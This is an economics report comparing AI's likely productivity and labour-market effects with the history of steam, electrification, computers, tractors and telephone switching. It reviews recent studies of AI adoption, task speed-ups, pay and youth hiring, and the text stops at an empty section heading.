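The last step took decades partly because it required more equipment. A motor that drives a group of machines only has to handle their average load, but individual motors must each handle their machine's maximum, so total motor capacity could be five to seven times as large. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had built for belts, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Small manufacturers had to wait for cheap electricity from power companies. Factories bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

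Manufacturers were also reluctant to scrap equipment that still worked, so power companies found it easier to sell to firms that were building new factories. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free. Some older factories never changed, and a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its shafts with electric motors in 1962.

Nobody collected comprehensive data on how many factories had a motor on each machine. Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies that the arrangement became common only after the First World War. Another sign is the horsepower installed per unit of capital, which individual motors would have raised. It was nearly flat from 1889 to 1919, then rose by 36% by 1929.

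### How much electricity explains

Productivity also rose faster in the 1920s if we take capital into account. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. A shared cause is more likely than a separate invention in each industry, and electrification reached almost every kind of factory.

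Expensive labour also contributed to the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage was 50–70% higher, relative to the general price level, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective, kept their workers longer and had more reason to save labour. David and Wright attribute the surge to both developments and do not try to separate their effects.

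Two countries can adopt the same technology to a similar extent and get very different productivity gains from it. British factories electrified later than American ones but faster, and had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s. British manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–1937, but it never came close to the American rate of 5%. David and Wright suggest that American firms gained more because they had more experience with high wages and could hire many more workers with a secondary education.

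The evidence for the whole economy is weaker. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that US TFP, adjusted for the changing quality of labour and capital, grew by about 1.4% a year over 1890–1966. The rate was only slightly higher in 1929–1966 than in 1890–1929. This suggests that electricity caused little lasting acceleration, although the 1890–1929 average hides the surge of the 1920s by combining it with three slow decades. The long-run figures fit Charles Jones's suggestion that great inventions may only have kept growth at its usual rate.

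*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) goes further and rejects the idea that TFP growth spread from one dominant technology such as electricity. In its new estimates for 1899–1941, TFP growth was lower than economists had thought and came from many different kinds of innovation. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer agree with David that factories gained from replacing shafts with wires, but disagree with him about how much of the nation's growth came from that change.

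### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. US productivity growth had collapsed just as companies were buying computers in large numbers. David puts growth in total factor productivity at 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 and 0.04% from 1966 to 1989.

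In *Computer and Dynamo*, the longer version of his article *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David replied with the history of electricity. He wrote that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos, or electric generators, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". On this view, it was too early to expect results from computers.

Another answer, from the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel in the 1990s, was that computers were too small a share of the capital stock to matter much. According to later figures from Sichel, which David cites, the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and software by 15% between 1987 and 1993. But hardware earned only 0.9% of national income and software 0.7%, so together they added about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth (0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7). This explains why computers did little to raise growth, but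 David objects that it doesn't explain why TFP growth fell almost to zero.

Oliner and Sichel later extended their estimates to 2001 and included communications equipment. The table uses their results, as reported by Crafts, to divide growth in US output per hour into the part due to information and communications technology (ICT) and everything else. All figures are in percentage points a year.

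| Period | Using more ICT equipment | Better productivity in making ICT | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 2.43 |

ICT accounts for the entire acceleration after 1995. Up to 2001, the gains came from making ICT equipment more efficiently and installing more of it. "Everything else" hardly changed, even though it includes any extra efficiency that companies gained by reorganising around computers. Uncounted investment in reorganisation, as in the productivity J-curve, could have hidden that extra efficiency. In the 1920s, by contrast, the surge appeared in the industries that used electricity.

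The boom ended in about 2004, and TFP growth slowed sharply even though computers, phones and networks kept improving.

This timing doesn't closely match that of electrification. David and Wright estimated that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories at the start of the twentieth century. Taken literally, the comparison would put the start of the computer surge nearly twenty years later, in about 2007. The surge came more than ten years before that, and growth after 2007 was slow. David and Wright had warned against such predictions. They thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come or when it would.

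Crafts thinks economists expected too much of ICT. Even in 1974–1990, it added 0.68 points a year to growth, compared with 0.38 for steam at its peak. Part of the difference comes from US statisticians adjusting computer prices for quality, but without that adjustment the ICT figure would still be about half a point. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compares computers with steam and electricity and also finds that computers made a relatively large contribution before 1995.

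The same arithmetic applies to AI. If AI systems earned 0.2% of national income and the stock of them grew by 50% a year, they would add 0.1 percentage points to growth. If they earned 2%, the same growth rate would add 1 percentage point. A technology growing very fast can go from a 0.2% share to a 2% share within several years.

### Tractors and farm horses

Productivity figures don't show what happens to whoever did the work before. US farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. The number of farm workers fell from 11.7 million in 1910 to 6 million by 1960.

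Many economists thought farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. Adjusted for inflation, an average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but farmers bought far more of them in the later decades. One study of the Midwestern corn belt concluded that for every farmer who had a tractor in 1929, another should have had one.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, found that adopting tractors slowly at first could have been farmers' best choice. In their model, farmers know about every tractor on the market, can rent one instead of buying it, and face no cost of switching. Each year they choose the most profitable combination of tractors, horses, labour and land. Adoption is still gradual and follows an S-curve, because tractors more than doubled in quality between 1920 and 1955, and because farming with horses took a lot of labour,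 which was cheap until the 1940s. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

Suppose that working a field takes 10 hours of labour and $5 of other costs with horses, or 3 hours and $12 with a tractor. The tractor saves money only if the wage is above $1 an hour:

| Hourly wage | Cost with horses | Cost with a tractor |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $10.00 | $13.50 |
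| $1.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $2.00 | $25.00 | $18.00 |

A farmer could therefore ignore a tractor for twenty years and then buy it at the same price, having learned nothing new about it. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. If the improvement in quality is left out, it predicts far fewer tractors than there actually were in every decade.

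Some of the model's good fit is built in, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity every year so that total output matched the real figures. Employment and land prices are better tests because they did not fit the model to those, and the correlations with the real figures are 0.73 and 0.67. Horses also disappear too quickly after 1940 in the model. The model shows that tractors could have spread slowly without anything holding farmers back, but it doesn't rule out that something did. It also takes the improvement in tractors as given, so it leaves out any obstacles that slowed the engineers.

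Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* finds that early tractors spread quickly where they were useful, but they were useful for only a few jobs. Adoption broadened once manufacturers developed a more general-purpose machine. AI may follow the same pattern, spreading quickly in programming and customer service but little elsewhere until systems can do other kinds of work.

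Wages could speed up or slow down the adoption of AI. If AI raises productivity and pay in general, the remaining human work becomes more expensive, and companies have more reason to automate it. But if AI lowers the pay of the workers it competes with, keeping them becomes cheaper, much as low wages in the early 1930s made it cheaper to keep horses.

### Horses as an analogy for workers

In his essay *Horses*, Andy Jones of Anthropic compares people to horses. He writes that engines improved steadily for about two centuries with little effect on horses, and then 90% of US horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Horses and mules on farms declined more slowly, falling by 88% between 1920 and 1960, or about 5% a year. Engines became good enough for one job after another, as the essay suggests, but farmers replaced their animals gradually.

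The analogy with horses also leaves out that workers can retrain, move to a city or vote for unemployment benefits, and that they buy the goods machines help produce. Farm workers are a better comparison. Millions of them found other jobs because cities had plenty of work that machines could not do. But if AI eventually does nearly everything that people are paid for, the comparison with horses becomes more relevant.

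### Telephone operators, one city at a time

The telephone company AT&T took far longer to automate a single job than US farmers took to replace most of their horses. Inventors developed automatic switching, which connects calls without an operator, in the 1880s. AT&T began to install it on a large scale only around 1920 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

*Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, one of two papers by Feigenbaum and Gross on this history, explains the delay. Operators had been more than half of AT&T's workforce, and almost every other part of the company had adapted its work to theirs. Automatic switching required changes to telephone numbers, customers' equipment and billing as well as to the switchboard. It paid off first in large cities, where connecting calls by hand was most complicated, and spread to smaller places as it became cheaper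 and those markets grew.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies how automation affected telephone operators. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T mechanised more than half of the US telephone network. The change was gradual nationally, but in any one city the company usually switched over in a single night, and most of the local operators' jobs disappeared. Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare them.

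Young women who reached working age after a switch were about as likely to have a job as those in other cities, because clerical and service work had grown. But ten years after a switch, the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or not working at all.

The study is some of the best evidence that a smooth national trend can consist of sudden local job losses. It gives less reason to expect an easy adjustment if those losses all came at the same time. AT&T had to manufacture equipment and install it in one exchange after another, so the national labour market had years to absorb the operators. Companies that adopt AI also have to reorganise, but they could all start on the same day.

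### Shorter delays between countries

Countries have also adopted newer technologies sooner after invention than older ones. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found this pattern in data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Part of that trend could come from the data, since nobody can yet observe a 45-year delay for something invented 30 years ago. In later work, Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries had caught up in how soon they first adopted technologies but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used them. People in almost every country can now use AI within days of its release, so the delay before first use has nearly vanished, but how intensively they use it matters more for productivity.

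There is less evidence that adoption within a country has become quick. Manuelli and Seshadri cite one study in which 21 innovations took an average of 15 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and another in which most of 265 innovations took 15 to 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and the diesel locomotives that replaced them took 25.

### How far the analogy reaches

The delay before a surge in productivity seems to have shortened from steam to electricity to computers, but the length of each delay depends on when we start counting. This makes the trend an unreliable basis for predicting when a surge from AI would come.

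| Technology | Possible starting dates | Start of the surge | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Newcomen's engine, 1712, or Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850 | 138 or 81 |
| Electricity in US factories | First commercial power, 1882, or a marketable alternating-current motor, 1892 | 1919 | 37 or 27 |
| Computers in the US | First commercial computers, 1951, or the microprocessor, 1971 | 1995 | 44 or 24 |

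The delay shortens with each technology if we use the later dates, but with the earlier dates it was longer for computers than for electricity. If the delay for AI began in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the shortest delay in the table would put AI's surge in 2036. If it began with ChatGPT in 2022, the longest would put the surge in 2160.

Three cases would be too few for a forecast even if the dates were certain, and economists chose them because they succeeded. Nuclear power seemed just as revolutionary in the 1950s. It grew from less than 4% of US electricity in 1971 to about 20% in 1990, then stopped growing as oil became cheaper again and nuclear waste remained expensive to handle. Because nuclear power didn't transform the economy, nobody studies it to find out how long a general-purpose technology takes to do so. Someone who looks only at the successes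 will conclude that every promising technology transforms the economy eventually. David and Wright had a related concern about economists' long lists of general-purpose technologies. They doubted that history was long enough for so many revolutions.

The surges were also temporary. Steam's contribution to British growth fell by almost half after 1870. TFP growth in US manufacturing dropped from more than 5% a year in the 1920s to about 2% in 1929–1937, and the computer boom lasted about nine years. Productivity followed an S-curve in each case, as we would expect from inventions that raise it mainly while users are switching to them. This pattern supports the gradual view as long as AI is the same kind of technology.

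None of the earlier technologies could do research. Steam engines helped produce more steam power by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and computers help engineers design better chips. But the ideas still had to come from people, whose number grew slowly. In the models, growth accelerates only if machines take over that work, so the lack of acceleration after 1769, 1882 or 1971 is weak evidence about whether AI could cause it.

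AI can do some of the work of fitting itself into a company, which an electric motor could not. But this help would have made little difference to factory owners who kept their old shafts because their existing factories still made money.

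## Studies of AI in firms and labour markets

Economists can now compare people and companies that use AI with similar ones that don't. AI often makes people much faster at a single task, but its average effect on pay and hours is close to zero. In several countries, employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI could partly do. These findings seem to conflict partly because different kinds of studies can measure different things.

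### Experiments on single tasks

In an experiment, researchers give AI to people chosen at random and compare their work with everyone else's. A staggered roll-out allows the same kind of comparison. If a company gives a tool to one team in March and another in June, the second team's work before June shows how the first would have done without the tool. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, used such a roll-out to study about 5,200 customer-support agents. Agents with an AI assistant that suggested replies resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. SKEMA Publika's *Artificial intelligence and employment* concludes from such results that much work of average quality is becoming cheaper.

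Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals took to finish writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. In experiments with 4,867 software developers at three companies, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, though the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

A smaller experiment by METR in 2025 had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers, working on software projects they knew well, took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. But the developers' mistake is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

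### From a task to a company

A large gain on one task saves little time overall if the task is a small part of the job. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard reported average time savings of only 3% among Danish workers.

A company's output rises only if its workers spend the time AI saves them on something customers will pay for. Answering calls faster doesn't bring a support centre more of them, so the centre gains only by cutting hours or giving its agents other work. Experiments also tend to leave out the cost of building the tool and fitting it to the job, because that work is done before they begin.

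### Manufacturers that lost productivity first

Studies that follow whole companies include these costs. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies US manufacturers that used AI before ChatGPT existed, for example to spot defects in products or predict when a machine would need maintenance. One of its datasets is a compulsory survey of plants in 2021, when about 23% used some form of AI. Another follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017.

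All their comparisons show an initial loss in total factor productivity (TFP), but the size of the loss depends heavily on the method. The table gives the loss for each one-standard-deviation increase in AI use.

| Comparison | Change in TFP (%) |
|---|---|
| Plants with similar size, management and equipment | −1.3 |
| The same firms before and after adopting AI | about −2 |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise | −44 |

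The first estimate could be too small, since well-run plants may adopt AI earlier, which would hide part of the loss. McElheran and colleagues therefore looked at plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. These plants used slightly more AI than the others, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and were less productive. The method divides the productivity gap by the difference in AI use, so a gap of about 5% produces an estimated loss of 44%. This division would magnify any unrelated difference between the two groups just as much. The estimate also applies only to the roughly 3% of plants where expertise determined whether they used AI. The average loss is probably closer to 1–2%.

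Among firms that survived from 2017 to 2021, those using AI in 2017 grew faster. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment over the four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. At younger plants, it was also associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity. Because these figures leave out firms that closed, they may make the recovery look better than it was. The data also don't record when each firm adopted AI, so they can't be used to measure how long the dip lasted.

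Older plants accounted for much of the loss, while young firms and firms expanding into new markets did better. Many plants at least 25 years old gave up management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary employees. Giving up these routines would lower TFP by 32%, which explains only about a third of the older plants' total loss of 68%. Percentage losses compound, so it would take a further loss of 53% to reach that total. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to the abandoned routines because they compare 32% with 68% directly.

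Some of the loss was real and would have remained even if statistics had counted the investment they miss in the productivity J-curve model. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff.

French companies seem to have had an easier time with AI of the same generation. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (2025), Aghion, Bunel and colleagues found that employment and sales grew at firms that adopted AI, although the effect on employment depended on what the firms used it for. Companies that expect to grow may be more willing to try AI, so some of that growth might have happened anyway. Chatbots should disrupt an office less than machine vision disrupts a production line, so the dip from generative AI could be smaller in both countries.

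### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly government records of their pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including customer support, software development and teaching. They compared how pay and hours changed for people who used chatbots and similar people who didn't. If users' pay had risen by 6% since ChatGPT's release and non-users' by 5%, the estimated effect would be 1 percentage point.

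The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero. As of December 2024, two years after the release, the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, people who reported large gains, and workplaces that had invested in AI.

Chatbots could still have been useful. If they saved 3% of working time and workers received half of its value in pay, pay would rise by 1.5%, which the study could not distinguish from zero. The study would have detected an average gain of 15%, as in customer support, even if workers had received only a fifth of it in pay.

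Work changed more than pay did. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided an in-house chatbot and trained people to use it, 93% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks where employers promoted the technology, compared with 8% where employers did not. The new tasks included checking AI's output and writing rules for its use. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. These people were too few to affect average earnings, and AI may not explain their gains, since many people change occupation for better pay anyway.

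Comparing AI users with non-users cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups. If AI made translation cheaper everywhere, translators who refused to use it would lose income too, and the difference between the groups might stay at zero. The records also end when AI agents could complete only much shorter tasks than they can today.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Payroll data are more recent, but they usually don't show who uses AI, so researchers rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, did this with records of 3.5 to 5 million US employees from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026.

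The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in its sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no gap of comparable size among experienced workers.

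The gap comes mainly from hiring. Young people did not leave or lose exposed jobs at a higher rate than other jobs, and base pay hardly changed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do a task for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment has been flat or rising, though this is less clear in newer data on how people use Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace the textbook knowledge a graduate brings to a first job more easily than the knowledge people gain from experience.

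So far this affects a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and just over half of them were in the more exposed jobs in 2022. The whole shortfall is less than 1.2% of all jobs, so it would be easy to miss in total employment.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have led employers to hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how much lower employment growth was among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

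| Occupations compared | Gap (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Similar sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Similar amount of remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Similar share of graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| Similar in all three respects | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Allowing for interest rates makes no difference to the gap. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that they later stabilised and then fell, while the gap kept growing.

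Pandemic over-hiring explains the beginning of the decline but probably not the rest. By mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones. That gain was gone by November 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused the loss. If companies had only been undoing their pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for roughly another 17 points. The results are also similar when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

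Differences in education are a more serious problem. The gap halves when we compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, and the remaining gap could be zero. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic, for example, might have made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that AI is especially good at what universities teach, so adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right. But young people's employment also fell in exposed occupations that employ few graduates, which is hard to explain by a weaker job market for graduates.

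Researchers still disagree about how much of the link between AI exposure and youth employment is explained by remote work. Lambert and Schindler found that it explains much of the link, using online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the ADP data, even when they followed the same method as closely as they could.

The 19% figure may also be too high for the US as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, exposed jobs did worse than others in the ADP sample but much better in the Census survey. The ADP sample also has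 a disproportionate share of large firms. It is probably a better guide to large private employers of office workers than to the whole economy.

### Evidence from companies that adopted AI

If AI is the cause, we might expect companies that use it to have cut their hiring of young people the most. The evidence conflicts. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. By contrast, a US study of 285,000 firms by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, summarised by AI World, found that from early 2023 hiring of junior staff slowed sharply at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment kept growing.

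The two studies define adoption differently. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum count firms that advertised for people to integrate AI into the business, which takes more commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. Those firms may also have over-hired more than other firms during the pandemic. Early 2023 was only a few months after ChatGPT's release, which seems too soon for AI to have replaced many beginners. Companies might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. In that case, some companies not yet using AI would also have stopped hiring, and comparing them with adopters would understate AI's effect.

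Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at companies that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. When people stay in their jobs, fewer positions open up for beginners, so some of the decline could have happened without AI replacing anyone.

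MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring in Canada. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also finds little sign of a large effect, but it finds hints that some people in the most exposed occupations are having a harder time finding work.

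Computer programming may be the clearest case. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that the industry's value added is growing in both France and the US, while its employment has been falling for two years, apparently mostly among young entrants. This could be because AI lets fewer programmers do more work, or because companies are cutting staff they hired during the pandemic.

### Which transition paths fit

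These results rule out that AI had already replaced large numbers of workers across exposed occupations. If it had, hours at Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots would have fallen by more than 2% by the end of 2024, and employment in the most exposed US jobs would not have grown up to mid-2026. The results are also evidence against companies benefiting as soon as they adopt AI, at least in manufacturing.

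The studies fit a slow start much better than a fast one, but all three views of the transition allow for a slow start. The manufacturers' losses and later growth resemble a J-curve. We would also expect large gains on single tasks with little effect on pay if the remaining human tasks limit what a worker or company can produce.

The decline in youth hiring could be an early sign of a larger fall in employment, because a change in hiring takes years to affect total employment. If 10% of a company's staff leave every year and it replaces only half of them, its workforce shrinks by 5% in the first year and by a total of 23% after five years. The change appears first among the youngest workers because employers hired all of them recently.

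If employers have permanently reduced their hiring of beginners, the gap should move up through the age groups. Most people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out are now in the next group, aged 26 to 30. In the ADP data, employment growth for that group is 5 to 7 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The estimate depends on which firms are in the sample, and only the 7-point estimate is clearly different from zero.

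The age pattern also differs from the computer era, when young people moved into computing-intensive occupations much faster than older workers did. Young people are now the ones missing from the occupations exposed to AI. If this continues, companies can't count on a new generation to bring the skills they lack, and the adjustment could be harder than it was with computers.

None of these studies tests whether growth will accelerate within years, because that depends largely on AI doing research and on systems newer than most of the data. Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, conclude that it is too early to determine even the total effect on jobs. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, 31% of those using generative AI said it had already made them more productive (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Over the next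 three years, firms expect larger productivity gains and moderately lower employment.

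## AI use and productivity in official statistics

US firms are steadily adopting AI, and workers use it more each quarter, though usually for a small part of their work. US productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before. Economists disagree about whether AI is already part of the reason.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% at the start of November, according to figures reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

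The longer trend is harder to follow because the Bureau has changed its question twice. Under the original wording, which asked about AI in "producing goods or services", the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. In October 2026, because of an executive order, it renamed AI "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). The share fell by 0.4 percentage points in the first survey with the new name and then recovered.

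Apart from the jump in November 2025, adoption has spread at an almost constant rate. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that, with the survey's first wording, the share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. This rise, from about 5.7% to 9.6%, gives a κ of 0.56 in the contagion model of diffusion. The later rise from 17.3% to 24.6% gives a κ of 0.50. If κ stayed at 0.5 and every firm eventually adopted AI, half of firms would use it around the end of 2028 and 90% in 2033. These dates depend on the assumed ceiling on adoption, which cannot be estimated from early data.

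Other sources give very different figures. Allen discusses an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) introduced a survey of workers in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* and have repeated it every quarter since. Ramp, which handles businesses' spending, counts how many of its customers pay for AI.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6 |
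| The same, weighted by employment | Winter 2025–26 | 32 |
| Workers whose firms use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78 |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Spring 2026 | 45.2 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | Spring 2026 | 39.2 |
| Work hours in which people use it | Spring 2026 | 6.3 |
| Work hours it saves, by workers' own estimates | Spring 2026 | 2.2 |

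Weighting by employment raises the Census figure because large firms use AI more. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50. Allen thinks differences in who answers the surveys explain the largest part of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. But in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that weighting by employment raises the Census figure for that winter only from 18% to 32%. Much of the gap must therefore have other causes. Executives may know about uses of AI that the person filling in the Census form does not, or they may feel pressure to say their company uses AI. Only about 10% of businesses answered the Census Bureau's detailed questions that winter, and they may not be typical either.

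The Ramp figure is the least representative. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) points out that it covers only Ramp's customers, misses free tools and includes subscriptions that staff rarely use. The figure is therefore weak evidence that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states.

According to Bick and colleagues, people have adopted generative AI at work as fast as they adopted the personal computer, and overall faster than they adopted either the computer or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Chatbots were easier to adopt because most people already owned a device that could run one and could try it for free, whereas a computer was a large purchase. The comparison also covers only whether people use the technology at all, and computers had been spreading for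 years before productivity growth picked up in 1995.

### Why a firm that uses AI may use it for little

A firm counts as an AI user whether it uses AI to write one advertisement or to run its whole claims department. Among firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that had used AI to replace some tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms saw no effect of AI on their total employment, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases.

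Workers in the same job also differ a lot in how much they use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked people which of their ten most important tasks they did with AI. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one occupation in six. AI use did not reach 70% for any single task. Experienced users applied AI to more tasks, which suggests that people have to learn to use it once and can then try it on other work. If so, use could keep growing within firms long after the number of firms using AI levels off.

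Researchers have also measured AI use from company records, by sorting conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot into work tasks. The results agree poorly with each other and with the survey, with all correlations below 0.4. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, although occupations that list this task employ only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract is drafting a legal document, but a classifier that doesn't know the user's occupation may label the conversation as editing. Bick and colleagues therefore think chat records are a poor guide to which occupations use AI most. Some research on youth employment relies on such records.

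Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from an estimate, based on Claude records, that AI can affect 14% of human work. They assume that people use AI for about a tenth of that work. Light use within firms can explain such a low share. Suppose 32% of workers are at firms that use AI, those firms use it for half of the tasks that suit it, and people doing those tasks use it 60% of the time. AI is then involved in 9.6% of suitable work (0.32 × 0.5 × 0.6).

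A tenth of 14% is 1.4% of all human work, whereas workers say they use AI in 6.3% of their hours. Part of the difference may be that an hour spent with AI includes a lot of the person's own thinking and checking. Korinek and colleagues also call their 14% conservative, because they count AI assistance at half weight and leave out tasks that people rarely use Claude for. If AI could affect 30% of work, 6.3% of hours would be about a fifth of that.

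With the scenarios' starting values, AI had raised total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.3–0.4% by mid-2026. If AI really saves 2.2% of hours, and employers put all of that time to good use, the gain is about 1.3%. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the saving at 1.6% of hours in 2024, when the survey began measuring it, so it has grown by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points a year. But workers estimate these savings themselves and can be wrong, as the developers in METR's experiment were.

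### US productivity in 2026

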